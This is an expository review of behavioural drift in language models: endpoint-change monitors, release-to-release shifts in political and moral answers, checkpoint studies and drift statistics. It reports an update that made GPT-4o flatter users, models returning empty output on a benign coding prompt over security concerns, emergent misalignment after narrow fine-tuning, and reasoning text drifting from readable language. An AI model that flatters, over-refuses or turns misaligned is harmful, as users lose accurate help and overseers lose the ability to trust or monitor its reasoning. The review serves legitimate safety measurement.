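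One alarm outside the laboratory has a confirmed cause. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, and Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In November the monitor had also watched several companies serving the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. It detected no change at the endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, but at another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint set off an alarm. A provider that spreads requests over different machines can look permanently unstable in this way, and its alarms then can't show when a change happened.

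A cheaper method, log probability tracking, has covered many more endpoints. It uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each token, which provide far more information per request than the text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints at 10 providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and none on the other 160, about 85% of the total. At Fireworks, another hosting company, the rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. The true number of changes is unknown, and the method will have missed some because it ignores small shifts and requires stronger evidence on endpoints that are always noisy.

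For the many APIs that don't return probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response. At a low temperature, a tiny shift in the model's probabilities changes which token it usually produces. The paper reports trying the method on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. This method may need new border inputs after each change, whereas Stability Monitor can keep its prompts.

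These methods can show an evaluator where to divide a series of behavior scores. If an alarm on September 10 separates two sets of scores, the evaluator can pool the scores on each side and compare the two averages, which is far more precise than comparing two single test dates. But none of the methods measures behavioral drift in the sense that matters to a safety team. Replacing a machine can set off an alarm without noticeably affecting refusals, and a distance measures the size of a change but not its direction.

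### Events with known dates

Companies also report dates when a model's behavior changed, and a good series of outside tests should detect those changes. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the new version flattered users so much that many called it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew it after a week. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o once a month would have had a 23% chance (7 days in 30) of testing during that week, and the tests before and after it would have shown a stable model.

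Other incidents were even shorter or affected fewer people. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's instructions in 2026 stayed in place for four days, so a monthly test had a 13% chance of falling within that period. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all those replies had been wrong, the average score would have dropped by 0.8 points, less than Kaplan's test could detect in its steadiest configuration. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests, which could have lowered the score enough to detect, but only for someone testing during that hour.

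Mistakes in settings can last longer. OpenAI accidentally reduced the "Extended" reasoning setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. Weekly tests at that setting would have been more likely to catch the change. Tests at any other setting would have missed it, however often they ran.

Complete replacements are much easier to detect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users immediately complained that it had lost GPT-4o's personality. In the October tests in the chat window, GPT-4o showed 7.40 negative behaviors per turn (standard error 1.33) and GPT-5 showed 2.26 (standard error 0.42). Even with only 14 conversations per model, the gap is more than three and a half times its own standard error. A series of outside tests that showed no change across that release would be too insensitive to be much use for detecting smaller changes.

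## How have moral and political answers moved from release to release?

A new release can change how a model answers contested questions, such as whether the rich should pay more tax or whether loyalty can excuse a lie. Researchers measure this by giving successive releases the same questionnaire and comparing the scores. Such comparisons are still uncommon. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues note in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that most research on bias tests a single version once.

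### Political answers

*Turning right?*, a 2025 study from Peking University, used the Political Compass Test, a 62-item online questionnaire that places respondents on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. The researchers repeated the questions thousands of times on several ChatGPT models (Desmarais, 2025, *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*). Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time but stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

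"Significantly" means only that chance is a poor explanation for the shift, which can still be small. Each axis of the test runs from −10 to +10. Suppose scores from a single run have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each of two versions takes the test 1,000 times. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of 0.045 points, so a shift of 0.09 points would count as significant. Repeating the test also doesn't remove the effect of how the items are worded. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that settings such as temperature barely affect the scores, while the phrasing of the prompt can change them significantly.

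*Changing Tunes* asked newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The questions came from real changes in regulation. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted to the right, which the paper describes as a small shift overall and a larger one for some topics and models. The shifts often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time.

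The two studies agree on direction, but the hedging makes the second result harder to interpret. In this invented example, a left-leaning answer counts as −1, a hedged one as 0 and a right-leaning one as +1:

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 30% | 20% |
| Hedged | 60% | 75% |
| Right-leaning | 10% | 5% |
| Average score | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Left-leaning share of answers that take a side | 75% | 80% |

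The average moves to the right even though the new release gives half as many right-leaning answers. Among the answers that take a side, the balance moves to the left. A model that starts left of center will appear to drift right whenever it becomes more cautious. This can happen even on the Political Compass, which has no neutral option, because a model that changes from "strongly agree" to "agree" on left-wing statements moves towards the center.

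How a study treats refusals matters for the same reason. If Chen and colleagues had dropped refusals from their 2023 opinion survey, they would have compared GPT-4's answers to nearly all the questions in March with its answers to only a fifth of them in June. Reporting the shares of left-leaning, right-leaning, hedged and refused answers separately avoids both problems.

Answers to questions about regulation can also change because a model's knowledge has changed. If a new release has learned from its training data that a rule passed and what happened afterwards, it may answer differently even though its values are the same.

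### Moral answers

Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) tracked changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that this study and others like it don't report the resolution of their measurements, so a reader can't tell whether a small shift exceeds the noise. With 14 models and several values to compare, a few shifts could also look significant by chance.

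Results from other studies of moral answers seem mixed. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used 116 short stories about moral violations. The stories come from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Within each provider's range, the larger and more capable models gave answers further from those of humans. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, used stories and the same theory to study six platforms and found mostly stable moral profiles.

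Both findings could be correct, because distance from people and the shape of a profile are different measurements. Suppose people rate violations of care at 70 out of 100 and violations of authority at 50. One release rates them at 75 and 45, and the next at 80 and 40. The second release is twice as far from the human ratings, but both releases rate care above authority, so their profiles look alike. Distance also doesn't show direction, so two releases can be equally far from the human ratings but in opposite directions.

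*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tracked the spread of answers as well as their average position across successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models. In all three families, the values were widely scattered in early releases and more tightly clustered in later ones. This change was clearest from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The paper attributes it to larger-scale pre-training.

The paper's own results suggest another explanation. When it compared base models, which have had only pre-training, with versions trained to follow instructions, the instruction training also tightened the cluster and moved its center. GPT-2 had no such training and GPT-5 has had a great deal, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of instruction training from that of other differences between the models. An early base model may also give scattered answers because it doesn't reliably understand that it should fill in a questionnaire,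 in which case the scatter reflects low capability and is weak evidence about the model's values.

### What else changes with a release

A release usually changes several things at once. The developer may use a new base model, newer training data, a different target for how the model should behave, and different default settings. If each of these can be old or new, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, but customers see only the one where all four are old and the one where all four are new. Comparing those two gives the total difference, but not how much each change contributed to it.

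Each cause could move a political or moral score by itself. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every Political Compass statement, and found a consistent shift as models got larger. A developer that releases a bigger model could therefore change the model's score unintentionally. Default settings can also change the score, since a release that reasons before answering may give different answers from one that responds immediately.

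Evaluators can separate some of this for open-weight models whose developers publish the base model too. Let B₁ and B₂ be the scores of the old and new base models, and I₁ and I₂ the scores of the finished models. Then

I₂ − I₁ = (B₂ − B₁) + [(I₂ − B₂) − (I₁ − B₁)]

The first part is the change in the base model, and the second is the change in what later training added. Suppose the share of left-leaning answers rises from 50% in the old base model to 54% in the new one, but falls from 60% to 58% in the finished models. The finished model's share fell by only 2 points because the base model's share rose by 4 while the contribution of later training fell by 6, from 10 to 4. However, base models continue a text instead of following instructions, so they may need a different prompt, and the difference in wording could account for part of either change.

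A change in one kind of behavior also poorly predicts changes in others. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed mostly stable from model to model, but results varied on tasks that required output in JSON, a strict data format. For one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON, citing security concerns.

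The test is too small to measure failure rates. A model that fails a task 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three runs and a 33% chance of passing all five. One of Sonnet 4's database functions passed every check one day and failed one check the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change to the infrastructure, but chance would explain it equally well.

### Releases are neither dates nor independent cases

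A chart with releases spaced evenly along the horizontal axis makes drift look steadier than it is. In August 2025, DeepSeek replaced a model that had been behind deepseek-chat for 150 days, and in late September it replaced one that had been there for only 7. If a score had moved 3 points both times, the drift per release would be the same, but the rate would be 0.6 points a month for the first change and about 13 for the second.

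Releases also don't form a single sequence. OpenAI sold GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the same time and updated both in June 2023. The seven Claude models in Chishti and colleagues' test come from three product tiers, so moving from a Haiku to an Opus changes size and price as well as generation. The series of releases also leaves out the candidates that developers rejected.

The 36 weekly rounds in *Changing Tunes* are good for finding when a change happened, but testing more often would not have produced more changes to study. If a provider released two new versions during that time, its series would contain two changes whether the models were tested weekly or daily.

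Repeating a questionnaire adds data points but not releases to compare. In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) ran the Defining Issues Test, which assesses the reasoning behind moral choices, ten times each on Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. Each run gave six scores, so the study has 240 data points, but they cover one transition at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

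Adding more models helps less than it appears to when they come from the same families. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put dilemmas about self-driving cars to 52 models, including several versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Models from one developer often share training data, guidelines and staff, so one decision can move all of them together. If n models come in families of m, and the scores of two models in a family have a correlation of ρ, the average score is only as precise as one from

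n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent models. Fifty models in five families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about nine.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared releases more carefully than most studies do. They tested three successive generations of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks, using three prompt templates for each. This gave 180 evaluations, averaging 200 questions each, and covered eight transitions between neighboring generations. The benchmarks are not value questionnaires, but the same design would suit one.

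Fan and colleagues mainly measure drift by the average size of a change, regardless of direction. Sampling noise keeps this average above zero even if nothing has changed. At 50% accuracy on 200 questions, two independent scores from an unchanged model differ by about 4 points on average. The researchers therefore compared the drift with the level expected from independent samples with no real change, and it was well above that level. The true noise is probably lower than this when both generations answer the same questions, so the comparison is cautious.

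The result also held with each model line left out in turn, so it doesn't depend on any single developer. That is good evidence that trust scores move between generations. But the average size of the changes doesn't show whether the models became more or less trustworthy, and four lines are too few to estimate how much a typical developer's models drift.

### Did the developer intend the change?

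Chishti and colleagues define behavioral drift as unintended change. This definition suits a company whose software has just stopped working, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because a deliberate decision and an accident could produce the same answers. A single edit can also have both intended and unintended effects. For example, when Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its replies short, the instruction shortened them as intended but also unintentionally lowered test scores.

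Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning can move a model's Political Compass score, but that politically rich texts didn't shift it differently from neutral ones. A move to the right is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained on right-wing material or wanted a more right-wing model. Similarly, Qi and colleagues (2024, cited by Kaplan) found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training.

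*Turning right?* proposes three causes for the shift in ChatGPT: changes in the training data, the number of interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot. These overlap, because conversations don't alter the weights of a released model and could change its values only if OpenAI trained a later version on them. Under any of the three explanations, the shift could have been intended or accidental.

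Evidence that a developer intended a change is stronger if a document written before the release states the change as a goal. If a developer announces that its next model will take fewer sides on elections, and the model then hedges more on elections, the change was probably intended. Evaluators can also test questions that the announcement doesn't cover. Suppose hedging rises by 20 points on elections and by 18 points on personal moral dilemmas. Only 2 points are specific to the stated target, and most of the change looks like a side effect. A change's absence from the release notes is weak evidence that it was unintended, because developers don't list everything they meant to do.

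A developer's response after release can also help show whether it intended a change. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days, which suggests that it had not wanted that much flattery. Keeping a change is harder to interpret, because the developer may have wanted it, overlooked it, or noticed it in testing and accepted it in exchange for something else. Only records of the tests and decisions made before release could distinguish these cases, and developers rarely publish them in enough detail.

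Even those records would show what the developer wanted, not what caused the change. To find the cause, researchers need a controlled experiment. They train copies of one base model, varying only one factor, such as the data or the training method, and give every copy the same questionnaire. They also need to repeat each training run several times, because runs that differ only in their random starting conditions may produce models with different values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, 2025) takes this approach to the later stages of training and separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. Customers can't run this experiment on a closed model because they don't have its base weights or training data.

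## What do series of training checkpoints show that releases cannot?

Releases show only where each training run ended, but researchers who have a model's checkpoints can see when a behavior changed during training. They know how many steps separate two checkpoints, they can save as many as their storage allows, and they can later test old checkpoints for things nobody had thought to ask about at the time. If they can afford it, they can also repeat the run with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and see which changes happen every time.

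Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on pairs of sentences in which one sentence breaks a rule of English grammar. On 24 of the 67 kinds of pair, the model gave the ungrammatical sentences a higher probability on average, both in the first 30% of checkpoints and in the last 30%, and no kind of pair went from right to wrong. A test of the finished model would also have found the errors on those 24 kinds, but it could not have shown that they began early and persisted.

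Dating a change is hard even with checkpoints. Manna and colleagues used two standard methods, and for the nine kinds of pair that the model learned late, the methods dated the change to step 20,367 and step 6,994 on average. One method compares the average score before and after each possible date and picks the date with the biggest difference. They gave an average of two checkpoints as much weight as an average of twenty, so chance can easily produce the biggest difference near either end of the series. Many of the dates this method picked are either at step 350 or after step 28,000, in a run of 30,800 steps. The checkpoints were also closer together early in training, so the early steps had more influence on the averages.

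### What changes from one run to the next

The score of training run r at step t has three parts:

y_r(t) = m(t) + u_r(t) + e_r(t)

Run r's measured behavior at point t in training is the sum of m(t), the average path of all runs with the same recipe, u_r(t), this run's departure from that average, and e_r(t), measurement noise. A release comes from one run, so outsiders can't tell whether a change in its behavior is typical of the recipe or an accident of that run. Averaging R independent runs reduces the error from u_r(t) and e_r(t) by a factor of √R.

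*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The sizes range from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the existing runs, this makes 50, each with 154 checkpoints, so researchers can compare how models trained with different random seeds develop. The seed determined both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so the runs can't show which of the two mattered more.

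Accuracy followed a similar path in nearly all runs, but individual answers did not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a test with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. So a developer could retrain one of these models with only the seed changed and find that more than a third of its answers were different. A null test on one set of weights would not detect any of this variation. Larger models probably agree with each other more, because they guess less often.

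Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest model size, ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error during training). A researcher who had only one of these two runs might have assumed its training was typical.

Scores for gender bias varied much more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are too small or too poor to be reliable, and that the runs don't really differ that much. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the scores alone. Testing the same checkpoints with many new questions would help, since real differences between runs should persist.

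### Late checkpoints as a measure of noise

Repeating a large training run is too expensive for most purposes. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs only one run. It divides the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores at the last n checkpoints by the average of those scores.

One test of whether variation among late checkpoints reflects a benchmark's noise used 20 models with a billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks with more variation among late checkpoints also had more variation between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Variation among late checkpoints is therefore good for ranking benchmarks by noise. The correlation doesn't establish that it is as large as the variation between runs, so the late checkpoints of one run can't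 simply replace repeated runs.

"Noise" here refers to short-lived but real changes in a model's answers from one checkpoint to the next. When software scores a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, it doesn't draw tokens at random, so one checkpoint gets almost exactly the same score every time. If the next checkpoint scores differently, the change in weights has changed the model's answers. Heineman and colleagues want to predict which training data will produce the better model, so they treat these changes as a nuisance. Averaging the final checkpoints removes some of them and makes the predictions slightly better. But it would also remove some of the information a developer needs to measure how much a model's refusals fluctuate during training.

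The measure also counts a steady trend as noise. If a score moves by β points per checkpoint, the trend adds

β²n(n + 1)/12

to the variance of the last n scores. With 30 checkpoints and a rise of 0.1 points at each, the trend alone produces a standard deviation of 0.88 points. If the other fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the estimate comes out at about 1.0, twice what it should be.

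Heineman and colleagues also define a measure for the whole run, which adds up the size of every change between checkpoints and subtracts the overall improvement. A steady rise counts as zero, but a steady fall counts as twice its size because subtracting a negative improvement adds to the total. That would be a serious flaw in a study of declining refusal rates.

The estimate can also be too low. Towards the end of a run, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Late checkpoints therefore differ less from one another than earlier ones do, and may differ less than checkpoints from the next fine-tuning stage.

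### A statistical model of many runs

An average path can be misleading if runs reach the same end by different routes. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, dealt with this by fitting a hidden Markov model to many runs at once. Such a model assumes that a run is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces measurements with its own average and spread:

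P(state k next | state j now) = A_jk

measurements in state k ~ Normal(μ_k, Σ_k)

Hu and colleagues fitted it in four steps:

1. They trained a network 40 times with different seeds and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance.
2. They rescaled each statistic within each run to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. An algorithm guessed the states' properties, estimated how likely each checkpoint was to belong to each state, and used those estimates to improve the guess, over and over.
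4. They repeated this with different numbers of states and chose the number that best balanced fit against complexity on runs they had held back.

The result is a map of states with a probability for each move between them. If a run has a 90% chance of remaining in its current state at each checkpoint, it will stay there for 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 checkpoints on average. Because the probabilities are per checkpoint, the checkpoints need to be roughly evenly spaced.

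On a modular arithmetic task (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113), some runs moved directly from the first state to the low-error state. Others passed through one or two extra states and took longer, sometimes by thousands of passes through the data. On an image-recognition task, all 40 runs followed the same route, but when Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilize the image network, its runs began to differ too. Variation between runs therefore depends on the training recipe, and an estimate from one recipe may not hold for another.

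Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and more time spent in it is associated with slower learning. They identified detours after the runs had finished and did not predict them. The states describe a model's weights, so a run could move from one state to another without any change in how the model answers questions about, for example, shutdown. The map is most useful as an example of how to describe change that happens in random jumps between stable periods.

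### Which stage of training moves a model's values?

Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tested checkpoints from throughout both stages, using four base models of 3 to 8 billion weights from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

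They asked every checkpoint 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and the death penalty, and collected five replies to each. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They used the probabilities it gave to all three options, not just its choice, and averaged them over replies and questions. Two authors checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92%.

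The paper reports two numbers for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability from the start of a training stage to the end. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning moved values quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the 3-billion-weight Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration was 38 points higher. The drift time was 0.09, or about 540 of roughly 6,000 steps, but the change may have been even faster because that is close to the first saved checkpoint. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share rose by 15. These shifts fit the training data,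 in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

Preference training on two widely used datasets changed much less, though one method, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from preference training as minimal, which is too strong for some of their results.

They suspected that the better and worse replies in these datasets mostly express the same values, and tested this with new pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. The table gives the percentage-point change in the rewarded stance for the same Llama model.

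| Method | Learning rate | Immigration, support rewarded | Immigration, opposition rewarded | Abortion, support rewarded | Abortion, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0000005 | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | 0.00001 | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

The data had a clear effect. DPO moved stances by at most 13 points on the three topics reported for one of the ordinary datasets, but by up to 90 points with the new pairs. The comparison between methods is weaker because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods' formulas, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, but some of the gap could come from DPO's larger steps.

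They also argue that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it rarely took before. The abortion result is a counterexample, because a share that rises by 90 points must start at 10% or less and end at 90% or more.

### Movement inside the model and in its answers

Checkpoints also let researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This is useful for studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions.

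Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits this way. For each trait, a method of this kind finds a direction u in the activations that separates replies showing the trait from replies that don't. The reading at step t is how far the average activation h has moved in that direction since the start:

reading(t) = u · (h(t) − h(0))

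Nghiem and colleagues trained a classifier on the seven readings and tested it on 468 checkpoints it had not seen, of which 217 were dangerous. It missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest. A simpler monitor that followed only the main direction of movement missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

At these error rates, a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false in routine use, where few checkpoints are dangerous. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so 468 of them provide less evidence than 468 separate runs would.

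According to Kaplan's summary of the study, internal readings gave little early warning, since they detected significant drift at about the same point in training at which the answers became measurably misaligned. But the readings can reveal drift that doesn't show in the answers. When Kaplan used the same monitoring code on the Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, the readings moved steadily with the share of harmful advice, even while reasoning kept the answers unchanged.

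A series of checkpoints can show whether a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned, which matters when a developer chooses which checkpoint to keep. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned large models on insecure code and saved eight checkpoints over 40 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. However, the test detects misalignment only once it is large enough, so a checkpoint that seems safe may already have started to drift.

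### Drift in the language of reasoning

Another kind of drift affects the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers often train this with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to stay readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the distance between the model and human language, measured by KL divergence:

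LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(a|x) ln[P(a|x) / π(a|x)]

P(a|x) is the probability that a person would write the text a (reasoning and answer) in response to x, π(a|x) is the probability that the model would, and the sum is over all possible texts.

Suppose people use each of two phrasings half the time. If a model uses the first 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.51, and if it uses the first 99.9% of the time, the KL divergence is 2.76. The total variation distance rises only from 0.40 to 0.50. KL divergence has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the model's probability of producing something people say approaches zero. It increases much less when the model adds things people never say. A model that writes gibberish 20% of the time and otherwise matches people exactly has a divergence of only 0.22. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so exchanging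 P and π in the 90% case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51.

Sullivan and Koller use the definition in their proofs, but it can't serve directly as a measurement because P is impossible to calculate in practice. Researchers can instead calculate a related quantity, the divergence between an early checkpoint and a later one. They draw replies from the early checkpoint, take the logarithm of each reply's probability under both checkpoints, and average the difference. This requires no judge model, but it doesn't distinguish a change in values from a change in punctuation.

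The paper proves that language drift can grow without limit under this kind of reinforcement learning but stays below a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning. Both results describe how much drift is possible, not how much usually occurs. The finite limit may be too large to matter, because it depends on the probability of the least likely text in the training distribution, which is tiny for long texts.

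A third proof shows that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof supports this less strongly than it seems to, because their measure of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning. A model gets the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one answer, and this alone makes the divergence infinite, even if its reasoning is clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change could come entirely from the answers, and that the proof doesn't establish how much drift a practical level of performance requires.

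Their experiments are more relevant to prediction. They report that language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when a task required something the base model couldn't already do. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different language habits. A developer could therefore learn from one run that reasoning tends to become stranger, but couldn't use it to predict which strange habits the next run would develop.

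### Why a rate per step is not a rate per day

Training affects a deployed service only when the provider replaces the model, which DeepSeek, for example, did at very uneven intervals. Multiplying the drift per training step by the number of steps a developer runs in a day therefore does not give the service's daily drift.

The rate per step isn't constant either, because it depends on what remains to be learned. In Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat run, the neutral share on immigration rose by roughly 38 points in the first 540 steps. At that rate it would have risen by more than 400 points over the whole stage, but a share can't rise by more than 100.

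Steps also differ between stages. In the same study, a step of supervised fine-tuning used 128 examples and a learning rate of 0.00002, while a step of SimPO used 32 pairs and a learning rate 40 times smaller. The objective changed as well, from imitating replies to preferring one over another. A stage's drift rate therefore says little about the next stage. To estimate the change between two releases, one would need to add up the contributions of all the stages:

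Δ = μ₁n₁ + μ₂n₂ + … + μ_Jn_J

where μ_j is the average drift per step in stage j and n_j the number of steps. Outsiders usually know neither. Even this sum works only if both releases come from one continuous line of training, because a new base model begins from a different point.

Most checkpoints are never released, and developers don't choose which ones to release at random. A developer might test eight checkpoints and release the one with the best safety score. If all eight were equally safe and their scores differed only because of measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the released checkpoint's score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. Retesting would then show a small decline even though the model had not changed.

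A developer could better estimate how much behavior drifts per year by measuring the change over a complete training cycle. It would repeat the whole cycle with several random seeds, including the choice of a final checkpoint, and measure how much each candidate's behavior differs from the old release's. Multiplying the average change by the number of releases planned for the year would give a rough annual rate, provided that later cycles used a similar recipe.

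## How are a drift rate and a drift variance estimated from a short series?

A series of behavior scores can change because of a steady trend in the model, random changes around that trend, and measurement noise from each test. An evaluator has to separate these three sources to estimate the drift rate and the drift variance. Ecologists face the same problem with animal populations, as do physicists with drifting particles, and their formulas apply here too. Those formulas also show that estimates from nine or ten versions of a model are very imprecise.

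### A random walk seen through noise

Let x be a model's true score, meaning the average it would get over endless repeats of the test. Over Δ months it changes by

x(t + Δ) − x(t) = μΔ + e, where e has variance σ²Δ

The evaluator doesn't see x. A test gives

y = x + ε, where ε has variance s²

The random changes e are independent from one interval to the next, and the errors ε are independent from one test to the next. This is a random walk with a trend, observed with noise. It assumes that nothing pulls the score back towards a norm and that the changes are not mostly rare jumps. An evaluator would have to check these assumptions separately.

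The variance of the random part grows in proportion to time, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of time. If σ is 3 points per square-root month, the standard deviation is 3 points after one month, 6 after four and 9 after nine. The drift rate μ is in points per month.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

A random walk in percentage points can wander below 0% or above 100%. It also treats a fall from 99% to 94% as no bigger than one from 55% to 50%, although the first multiplies the failures by six. Log-odds avoid both problems:

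L = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of 0.20 in log-odds, and the same increase in log-odds from 95% leads only to 95.9%. Hakoyama (2025) makes a similar change of scale in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, modeling the logarithm of an animal population because the population itself can't fall below zero.

On the log-odds scale, the noise depends heavily on the score. With n independent replies, s² is about 1/[np(1 − p)], so 200 replies give an s of 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.51 at 98%. The evaluator therefore needs a separate s² for each test. A score of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so evaluators usually add half a reply to each count, which turns 200 refusals and no compliances into 200.5 and 0.5. The log-odds and percentage scales are close to proportional between about 20% and 80%, so the example below uses percentage points.

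### The drift rate depends on the length of the series

If the tests had no noise, the best estimate of μ would use only two of them:

estimated μ = (last score − first score) / T

where T is the total time. The changes between tests add up to the overall change, so every score in between cancels out. The estimate has variance σ²/T, which doesn't depend on the number of tests. An evaluator who tests daily instead of monthly learns nothing more about μ. Hakoyama finds the same limit in forecasts of extinction, where extra counts within a fixed period soon stop helping and only a longer period narrows the estimate further.

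With noise at both ends, the variance becomes

σ²/T + 2s²/T²

In an invented example, nine monthly versions of a model span a T of 8 months, σ is 3 points per root month and s is 2 points. This s is realistic, since the smallest drifts that Kaplan's self-interest test could detect correspond to an s of about 0.6 to 2.7 points. The standard error of μ is then √(9/8 + 8/64), or about 1.1 points a month. If the estimate of μ were −1 point a month, the 95% interval would run from −3.2 to 1.2. Perfect tests would reduce the standard error only from 1.12 to 1.06, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from random changes in the model.

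Even without noise, detecting a drift of 1 point a month with 80% power takes

T = (2.8 × σ/μ)² = (2.8 × 3/1)²

or about 70 months. By then a drift of that size would have moved the score by 70 points.

Real changes can be detected in much less than six years. Suppose the score in the example falls by 10 points over the eight months. The measured fall has a standard error of √(2 × 4), or 2.8 points, so the model has almost certainly changed. But the estimated rate is −1.25 points a month with a standard error of 1.1, which is only weak evidence that the score tends to fall and will keep falling. A safety team needs the measured fall to decide whether the current version is acceptable, and the estimated rate to predict anything about the next one.

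For a long random walk, the slope of a straight line fitted through all the scores has 20% more variance than the endpoint estimate. Ordinary regression software also treats the scores as independent scatter around the line, so the standard error it reports is usually much too small.

### Removing noise from the drift variance

The scores in the middle of the series do help with σ². For tests one month apart, the observed differences are

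d₁ = μ + e₁ + ε₁ − ε₀

d₂ = μ + e₂ + ε₂ − ε₁

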